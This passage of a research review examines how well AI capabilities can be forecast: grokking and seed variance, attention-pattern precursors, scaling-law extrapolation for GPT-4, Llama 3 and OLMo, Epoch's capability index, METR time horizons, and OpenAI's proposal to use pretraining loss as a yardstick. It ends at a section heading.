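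For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized answers. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation method gradually formed while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy then rose suddenly as training removed the memorized answers. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak and colleagues, 2022) had already shown mathematically that training on a similar puzzle makes "continual progress that is invisible to loss and error metrics".

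These results show that a network can still be learning while its score is flat. They are of limited help to forecasters, because Nanda and colleagues needed the fully trained network to know what to measure earlier in training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this is typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues write that they had no way to predict when the jump would come. They also found that grokking disappeared when the network had enough data, so it may be uncommon in language models trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

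### When luck decides which runs succeed

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size on addition and 250 on a counting task, whereas researchers usually train one model at each size and fit a line to the results. The runs at a given size differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In the addition task, the networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

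At many sizes, some networks could handle the longer problems and others mostly could not, so the scores fell into two clusters. As size increased, the proportion of successful networks and their average score both rose gradually. But the most common score jumped from low to high once successes outnumbered failures. A researcher who trains only one network per size will usually see a score close to the most common one.

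If 30% of runs at a given size succeed, three runs will all fail with probability 0.7³, or 34%, and the researcher may conclude that the size is too small. The researcher would need nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Suppose the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that a successful run scores 80 while a failed one scores 0. Averaged over many runs, the score rises by 16 points at each step. But with one run per size, there is a 57% chance that the only change is a jump from 0 to 80, which could come at any of the four steps. In most of the remaining cases, the score goes up and down.

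A single run per size can also produce a smooth line if every run happens to land in the successful cluster, because the scores in that cluster improve steadily with size. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues picked out one seed whose scores jumped and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line, with the same data and settings.

Still, no addition network succeeded below a certain size. The cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the team varied width instead of depth. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a forecaster who relied on single runs would probably have overestimated the minimum size, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

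The clusters remained when the team scored each answer by a continuous measure, the loss on its worst token, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

For a more realistic test, the team took Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, already trained, reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, nearly all of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. With 10%, their scores split into two clusters, and above 20%, all of them scored around or above guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all did so at 10%.

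The models in the low cluster had failed to answer in multiple-choice form, so the split was largely due to format rather than knowledge. Even so, the language-modeling loss across the 80 runs followed a smooth distribution with a single peak, so a developer watching only the loss would not have seen the split.

Training a frontier model 80 times is far too expensive, so nobody knows how much luck matters at that scale. If it does matter, forecasting a single score is the wrong approach. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting the probability that a run succeeds and, separately, how well a successful run will do.

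### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what is different inside a run that succeeds. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten training runs at each of five sizes, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps for most of training.

Pythia models, like most language models, are transformers, which contain many components called attention heads. As the model processes a token, each head draws information from earlier tokens. The head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much it draws from each one. A sparse pattern puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens.

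One well-studied ability depends on two such patterns. Suppose a text contains a rare name, "Mira Voss", and later the word "Mira" again. A previous-token head has already recorded at "Voss" that "Mira" came before it. An induction head can then find the token that followed "Mira" and raise the probability of "Voss". This lets a model continue sequences that it never saw in training, and researchers regard it as a basic part of in-context learning.

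Baherwani and colleagues tested models on copying, repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They counted an ability as present once the model's most likely next token was correct. The training step at which this happened varied widely between runs of the same model size, and some small models never reached that point. Larger models reached it sooner on average, and on the copying task all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

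To test whether attention was responsible, the team copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had the ability into the one just before it, leaving the earlier checkpoint's weights unchanged. Replacing only the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do much of the necessary processing but was attending to the wrong tokens.

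Experiments with artificial tasks suggest why larger models learn these patterns sooner. Patterns became harder to find as the text got longer, and in one task no model made progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the models' attention toward the right tokens, progress began after about 100 steps. Adding attention heads also helped. The researchers suspect that each head is a separate chance to find a useful pattern, so larger models, which have more heads, get more chances.

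This fits the quantization model, in which separate skills appear abruptly, but it makes the model less useful for predicting when they will appear. All the Pythia runs used the same data, so each skill was equally useful in every run, yet it appeared at different times. At best, a skill's frequency would give a forecaster a range of times when it might appear.

The study used a single example of each task, and other examples of copying became solvable at different times, with only partly overlapping sets of heads. The tasks are elementary and the models are tiny by current standards. The researchers also took the crucial patterns from a checkpoint that already had the ability, so the method can explain an ability after it appears but can't forecast it.

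### Forecasting an ability partway through training

Induction needs a previous-token head, so the formation of that head might be a precursor, a measurable change that comes before the ability and could serve as a warning. Howe (2026) tested this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, using a rule strict enough that the prediction could fail.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, using identical settings but different random seeds. The alarm for induction went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. Howe counted induction as present when the model's advantage on repeated text passed a fixed threshold in two consecutive tests. Another 15 models could not learn induction because their text contained no repetition or they had only one layer, so any alarm in them would be false.

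In all 30 models the alarm came before the ability, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The models set off the alarm in almost exactly the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). None of the 15 blocked models set off the alarm.

A rule based on training loss, with a threshold Howe chose in hindsight to give it the best chance, achieved the same rank correlation. But rank correlation doesn't measure how early a rule gives warning. This rule's median lead was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the ability as it arrived.

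Howe then used half of the 30 runs to set the width of a forecast interval and tested it on the other half. The intervals were 300 steps wide, and all 15 contained the step at which the model acquired induction. This is a real but modest improvement over ignoring the precursor. The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the middle of that range would have been at most 875 steps off. The timing of induction is fairly consistent, and forecasting may be more useful, but also harder, for abilities whose timing varies more.

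For the blind tests, Howe published the rule before training the new models and scored it once. The third blind test in the table evaluated a revised rule.

| What changed | Rule | Forecasts that contained the true date |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | Alarm plus 825 to 1,125 steps | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | Alarm plus 825 to 1,125 steps | 9 of 10 |
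| A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

Howe had to revise the rule because the ability follows the alarm by a fixed number of steps only when training proceeds at the same pace. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, made the gap 2.27 times longer. But across 80 runs with various settings, the alarm came about 84% of the way from the start of training to the appearance of the ability. Howe has no established explanation for this figure. The revised forecast is also less precise. With an alarm at step 5,000, it would range from step 5,550 to step 6,800.

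In the most instructive experiment, Howe tried to make the rule fail. In the first language, a previous-token head had little use except as part of induction. Howe built a "trap" language in which looking back one token also helped with ordinary prediction, and trained ten models on it that could not learn induction. The head formed in all ten, so the simple precursor gave a false alarm each time.

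The fix was to raise the alarm only when the head had formed and the model had also started to do slightly better on repeated text. Neither signal was reliable alone in the trap language. Together they gave no false alarms in the ten blocked models. In ten models that could learn induction, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the models learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Ten blocked models are still a small sample. A rule that gives a false alarm in 25% of such runs would give none in ten runs about 6% of the time.

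Public models offer some support outside the laboratory languages. In Pythia and in two generations of OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open models, the previous-token head appeared before the ability to copy. Early in training, at 1 billion tokens, a checkpoint from the newer OLMo series had the head but could not copy. But these series have too few runs, and checkpoints too far apart, to test the timing rule.

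All of this evidence concerns one elementary ability in small models, and researchers already knew its mechanism. Most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Developers of frontier models also can't calibrate an alarm on dozens of similar runs, and they don't have comparison models that can't learn the ability, though Howe thinks they could build some. The warning comes after most of the training needed for the ability, so developers have time to prepare tests and safeguards but not to reconsider the run.

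A general signal that required no knowledge of the mechanism would be far more useful. Howe tried one in earlier experiments on grokking, and at first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it raised false alarms on new runs, and it turned out to have been responding mostly to Howe's changes to the training process.

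## Tests of scaling extrapolation within a model family

Developers can forecast a model's score without knowing why an ability appears. They train a family of small models that share the planned model's design and training data, fit a curve to their scores, and extend it to the planned size. Extrapolation is most likely to work in this setting because the models differ only in scale. Several groups have published such forecasts along with the finished model's results.

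### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. In the first, the forecaster uses the small models to fit the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, a and b are positive constants that come out of the fit. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, so once a developer has decided how to divide a compute budget between size and data, the formula gives a loss.

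The second step converts the loss into a test score with an S-shaped curve:

score = g + h/(1 + exp(k(L − L0)))

Here g is the score from guessing, h is the most a model can gain above that, L0 is the loss at which it has made half of that gain, and k sets how steep the rise is. In this step, forecasters often use the loss on the correct answers to the test questions instead of the loss on general text, and they then fit the first formula to that loss as well.

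The S-curve can turn a small error in the loss into a large error in the score. Suppose g is 0, h is 1 and k is 50, so that score = 1/(1 + exp(50(L − L0))). If the forecast loss is L0, the forecast score is 50%. If the real loss is 0.02 lower, which is an error of only 1% for a loss of about 2, the score is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If it is 0.02 higher, the score is 27%. On the flat part of the curve, the same error has little effect on the score, which is 0.7% at a loss 0.10 above L0 and 1.8% at a loss 0.08 above it. A forecaster can therefore predict the scores of several models in a row almost exactly and then be badly wrong about the next one.

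The forecaster also has to estimate k and L0, and scores from models on the flat part of the curve barely help with either. The same is true of the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found.

### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two forecasts that the company made before training ended. One was for GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law plus an irreducible loss term to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It accurately predicted the final loss shortly after training began, without looking at partial results.

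The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = r·C^(−s)

where C is training compute and r and s are positive constants, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For the third-easiest group, the only one it charted, the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

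This was a real forecast and a long extrapolation, but it predicted a narrower quantity than "coding ability". Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives heavy weight to the problems a model rarely solves. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%. The choice of problems narrows the forecast more. Very low pass rates are hard to estimate, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore didn't cover problems that GPT-4 sometimes solves but small models never do, which is how an emergent ability would appear in this kind of test.

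OpenAI also reported a task on which extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction of change, commenting that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Researchers call this fall and recovery U-shaped scaling. A curve fitted to the falling part would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than much smaller models. Wu and Lo found that models get worse at hard questions before they get better, which suggests how this can happen.

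Meta used the two-step method for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the forecast for ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science. Meta trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOPs and related their compute to their loss on the correct answers. It then fitted an S-curve to predict accuracy from that loss. The final model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times as much as the largest small run, and the forecast only slightly underestimated its accuracy.

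For the second step, Meta added results from its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs, so it did not have to estimate the upper part of the S-curve from small models alone. A developer whose new model will be the first to reach the steep part of the curve has no such results to add. The Llama 3 report shows this forecast for only one benchmark. Both companies chose which forecasts to publish, so their successes are weak evidence of how often the method works.

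### Tests on more benchmarks

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu et al., 2024) forecasts the scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The forecasts are based on 16 smaller models, which had at most 1.3 billion parameters and together used less than 1% of the compute of the two target models. The largest small model used about 1/80 of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter target and 1/200 of that of the 13-billion-parameter target.

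On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the true scores. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. The forecasts were worst on ARC Challenge, at about 17% below the true score, although Meta's forecast had worked on that benchmark.

Much of the ARC error came from the first step, and other versions of the method did better. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the loss on the correct answers with the loss on general web text, the ARC Challenge error for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 1.4%. But the same change raised the MMLU error for the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.7% to 5%. Someone forecasting a real release would have to choose a version for each benchmark before seeing the result.

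The question format also matters. The researchers presented each answer option separately and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. It is more common to list the options and ask for a letter, but models can't handle that format until they have several billion parameters. Small models would have scored at chance even when they had the relevant knowledge, so there would have been no trend to extrapolate.

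Other researchers doubt that the detour through loss is worthwhile. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, went directly from compute C to accuracy Q with the law

−log Q = A/C^α

after rescaling multiple-choice accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. This looks like a plain power law, but as a graph of accuracy it is S-shaped. In their comparison, the direct law missed by 2% of the true score on average, and the two-step method by more than 6%. The two-step curves often fitted the small models better and still extrapolated worse, which they attribute to errors in the first step growing in the second.

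Bhagia's team had also tried to predict accuracy in one step and missed by more than 30 points on average. This conflicts less with Krajewski and colleagues' result than it appears to, because the two teams used different formulas and Krajewski's team extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute of their fitted runs, compared with 80 and 200 times for Bhagia's targets. Nobody has shown that the direct law holds over the range of compute needed to forecast a new flagship model.

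Krajewski's team also fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and found that the fits became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed by task. Even then, the forecasts were worse on harder benchmarks. The average error was 4.7% across all 12 benchmarks, but 9.7% on the school math problems of GSM8K and 13.4% on the programming test LBPP.

### How many tasks follow a trend

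Researchers tend to test forecasting methods on benchmarks whose scores follow a clear trend. Bhagia's team, for example, left out two benchmarks because their scores were too noisy. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked all 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed low before improving suddenly.

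The figure of 39% somewhat understates how well the two-step method works, because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed tasks with S-shaped curves as irregular, although the method's second step exists to fit such curves. Still, a forecaster can fit an S-curve properly only after some models score above chance, so "irregular" is a fair description of a task on which every small model scores at chance.

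How scores on a task changed with scale also depended on the experimental setup. Lourie's team compared two studies that used some of the same training text and test tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies used different architectures and prompts, and one offered fewer answer options. Irregular scaling is therefore partly a property of the test, and a benchmark that scales predictably in one laboratory may not do so in another.

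The relationship between loss and benchmark score can also depend on the text used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a scene, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when the team measured their loss on web text. When the team compared the same models' scores with their loss on computer code, one group appeared much better than the other at equal loss.

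### Probability on the wrong answers

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through the scoring process and identified a difficulty specific to predicting scores on multiple-choice tests. The correct option has to beat every other option, so the score also depends on how much probability the model assigns to the wrong ones, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure.

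A model can have the same loss on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question whether it gets the question right or wrong. Suppose it puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct option out of four. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model picks the correct one. If it puts 0.5 on one wrong option, it picks that option instead.

Growth in scale can make this worse. A language model can continue a question with any words at all, so a weak model gives most of its probability to text that is not among the options. A better model recognizes what a plausible answer looks like, which raises the probability of the correct option and often of an attractive wrong one. Here is an invented example, in which A is correct:

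| Option | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| All other text | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The larger model gives the correct answer, A, twice the probability that the smaller model does, so the loss on A falls from 2.30 to 1.61. But both models give A 40% of their total probability on the four options, and the larger model chooses B, which changes the score on this question from right to wrong. A forecaster who predicted the fall in loss perfectly would have expected an improvement.

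Schaeffer and colleagues used five model families and twelve benchmarks to measure how much predictability is lost at each step of scoring multiple-choice answers. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. After they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to right-or-wrong scores lowered the correlations further.

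The Brier score smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 reanalysis, but it didn't make individual answers easier to forecast, because it also depends on the wrong options.

Schaeffer's team argues that these shifts don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. The argument is sound, but the team measured correlations on single questions and did not forecast any benchmark averages. Bhagia's forecasts for MMLU were within 2 points despite this problem, so its effect on an average must sometimes be small. Schaeffer's team suggests fitting a separate curve to every wrong option of every question. It leaves open whether anyone could extrapolate those curves, because the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for any given probability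 on the correct answer.

The mechanism doesn't apply to tasks with free-form answers, such as writing a program, because they have no list of wrong options to compete with the right one. On those tasks, trouble more likely comes from errors that compound over many steps.

### Better tuning and less noisy tests

Some failures of extrapolation come from testing too few hyperparameters on small models. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training and that training does not adjust. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are far more sensitive to these settings than large ones. They fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they kept the best of 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no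 scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

Their measurements suggest why. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four combinations will miss that range 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% at the larger one. The small models will then usually look worse than they could, so the curve through the results will look too steep and the forecast for a large model will tend to be too optimistic.

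Tuning this thoroughly is feasible because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But long extrapolations can still be unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent sets of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed near the data and diverged further out, mainly because the fits gave widely different estimates of the irreducible loss. Two invented curves show the effect. One is L = 1.0 + 2.0·C^(−0.05) and the other is L = 1.7 + 1.3·C^(−0.0826), where C is compute relative to the smallest run.

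| Relative compute | Loss if E = 1.0 | Loss if E = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 100,000 | 2.12 | 2.20 |

If the runs only go up to a relative compute of 100, a little noise would make these curves indistinguishable. At a thousand times that compute, their predicted losses differ by 0.08. If a task has the steep S-curve from the earlier example, with L0 at 2.20, one curve implies a score of 98% and the other 47%. OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated further in compute and succeeded, so this problem is not inevitable, but a good fit to the small models can't rule it out.

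Benchmark scores can also be noisy. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's score moves between checkpoints near the end of training, when the model is barely changing. For one-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points. Across 30 benchmarks, those with more noise tended to have larger errors in forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's score, with a correlation of 0.65. Averaging the small models' scores over several checkpoints reduced the forecasting error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

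Heineman and colleagues got larger gains by replacing right-or-wrong scores with bits per byte, the model's loss on a reference answer divided by the answer's length. This reduced the relative forecasting error on 73% of the benchmarks. The error fell from 38.6% to 5.9% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 1.0% on MBPP, a programming test, but rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test.

These gains are smaller than they appear because the two errors are in different units. On a steep curve, a 1% error in the loss can produce a 23-point error in the score, as in the first example. Bits per byte are also further from what a user or an attacker cares about, since a program can work perfectly without resembling the reference solution. The measure is still useful for tracking progress on tasks that small models always fail, but the forecaster eventually has to convert it into a success rate.

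### Equal loss and the training data

The second step assumes that models with the same loss have about the same abilities. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test when this holds. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. When the training data stayed the same, the relation between the two losses hardly changed with model size, optimizer settings or even architecture. Transformer-based Llama models and Mamba models, which have a very different design, followed nearly the same curves.

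Changing the training data moved the curves substantially. The team trained two Llama models with 417 million parameters, one on C4, a broad collection of web pages, and one on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational content. Both models had an average loss of 3.58 on five text collections. On the correct answers to MMLU's exam questions, the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.24, compared with 5.33 for the C4 model. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag. The average loss alone would not have predicted the difference on MMLU.

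Changes in training data limit how far a forecaster can extrapolate a scaling curve from one generation of models to the next, and developers routinely make such changes to improve their models. In an extreme case, Krajewski's team trained models on C4 alone, and performance on code and math dropped to chance while general question answering still improved with scale.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured loss on the answers rather than accuracy, which matters for emergent abilities. Their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, yet the models' loss on its answers followed the same kind of smooth curve. But general loss can miss differences in ability, as it did with the split in exam scores among Zhao and colleagues' retrained Qwen models.

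### Abilities without a benchmark

For an ability that the developer didn't aim for and nobody has written a test for, the developer can take only the first step, which is to forecast the new model's loss on general text. That forecast may be very accurate, but the developer has no S-curve to convert it into a score.

The loss forecast alone provides very little information about such an ability. A forecasting error of 0.02 is nearly 3,000 times larger than the drop in loss from mastering arithmetic in the earlier example. Measuring loss on more specialized text, as OpenAI did with its own code, would make the change easier to see, but someone must first suspect which kind of text would show it.

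Equal loss offers some reassurance when a developer builds a cheaper replacement for a model that people have already used widely. If the new model has the same training data and reaches the same loss, it should have about the same abilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance" (Lourie 2026). The evidence for this comes from known benchmarks and mostly small models, so applying it to unknown abilities is an assumption, though a reasonable one. The evidence also covers only pretraining, not later reinforcement learning or new tools.

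A forecast would be most valuable for a new flagship model, but no earlier model has a comparable loss, because the new one is meant to have a lower loss than any before it. The developer can predict how far the loss will fall below the tested range, but not what the model will be able to do at that loss. Writing a test as soon as someone thinks of an ability helps only if smaller models sometimes pass it. OpenAI had tests and known solutions for the 15 hardest HumanEval problems but still had no forecast for them.

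## Trends across released models

Forecasters outside the AI companies can't train a family of small models to match each new flagship, but they can test the hundreds of models that developers have already released. These models cover a wide range of ability, and their scores include the effects of post-training. Unlike a controlled family, they also differ in training data, tokenizer and design, so forecasters need a common scale before they can fit a curve to their scores.

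### One scale for many developers

Training compute is a poor common scale for comparing models because some developers get far more ability out of it than others, and many don't publish how much they use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 releases with less than 10^26 FLOPs (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), though outsiders had estimated far more.

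Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, infer a model's general ability from its test scores. The approach assumes that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. In a simplified version with one ability, θ, each developer's family f follows its own line

θ = u_f + w_f·log C

where C is training compute, and u_f and w_f describe how efficiently that developer turns compute into ability. All the families share a single curve for each task:

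score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and a sets how steeply the score rises. If one developer needs ten times as much compute as another to reach the same θ, their models lie on different curves when plotted against compute but on the same curve when plotted against θ. A forecaster can therefore use both developers' models to fit the curve for a new task, then use one developer's line to predict where its next model will fall on that curve.

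This costs far less than training a family of models, but, like the two-step method, it works poorly while every model scores near zero. It also fails if a developer trains a model specifically for the task, because this training can raise the score with little change in θ.

Epoch AI, a research group, puts models on a common scale with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines nearly 40 benchmarks. A single benchmark can't support a long trend because, as Epoch AI notes, the best models tend to reach the top of it within one to three years. The index connects easy and hard benchmarks through the models that have taken both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of math tests, in which model i answers question j correctly with probability

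1/(1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Suppose a is 1 for both an easy test and a hard one, and a model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. The hard test is then 2 units more difficult. If model X scores 50% on the easy test and model Y scores 50% on the hard test, Y is 2 units ahead of X, even though they have no test in common. Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

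### How well the index's trend has predicted

Epoch tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, compared its predictions with the models released over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On the ECI, the math index and a measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

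A forecaster could have used the second line only after reasoning models existed. On Epoch AI's current scores, a line through GPT-4 (126.2 in March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130 in June 2024) would have predicted 132.5 for the best model of April 2025. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released that month, scores 147.1. The forecast would have been too low by 14.6 points, about a year of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since reasoning models appeared.

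The same simple extrapolation works much better within the reasoning era. A line through o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and GPT-5 predicts a score of 162.4 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month, scores 162.5. The close match was partly luck, since a line that starts from o1, released three months after o1-mini, predicts 159.6. But that error of about 3 points is still small compared with the error caused by the change of method.

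The trend has therefore been a good guide while developers kept improving the same kind of model, but it did not predict the new kind, for which a forecast would have been most useful.

### Time horizons

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), describes 170 tasks that the researchers gave to both people and AI agents, which are models with software that lets them act. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

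To find it, a tester can fit the success rate p on tasks of length t with

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and on 10% of tasks that take 243 hours, or about six working weeks. The 50% mark is a convention, and a forecaster concerned with misuse may care more about the 10% mark, because an attacker who can tell success from failure can simply try again.

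The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimated then that horizons doubled every seven months. That trend implied a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year. The forecast from the original trend was too low by a factor of almost four, and it would have put a 27-hour horizon more than a year too late.

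According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report qualified its first estimate by noting that the doubling time might have shortened to between three and five months in 2024, but only six models supported this. Those rates would have implied a horizon of between 16 and 100 hours by November 2026. The true figure falls inside that range, but the range is too wide to have helped a developer much in planning tests.

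The comparison between the two dates is also approximate, because METR had to write new, harder tasks to measure the later models. Longer horizons are harder to measure because timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and a tester needs many such tasks with several people on each. Models also now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, so the human results no longer provide an upper reference point. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that a program can check. Much skilled work has no such answers, and success on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to how well models would do it.

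The pace may also change because AI now does part of the research that produces the next model. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR investigation of Anthropic. The investigation found that progress on the company's internal version of the ECI was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR's investigators concluded that AI automation is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued, though the public version of their findings omits the reasoning. If they are right, forecasts that extend past progress at a constant rate will tend to be too low.

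### OpenAI's case for loss as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques for making AI useful only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text (Pachocki, 2026). He therefore proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't need new tasks every year, and use it to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

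According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%.

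This forecast gives a level but no specific ability, test, pass mark or probability, so almost any impressive result from a model at 0.69 would seem to confirm it. The link between 0.76 and mathematics was also observed only afterward. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer preparing for a model at 0.69 would learn from the forecast to test more, but not which abilities to test for.

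### When the loss will reach that level

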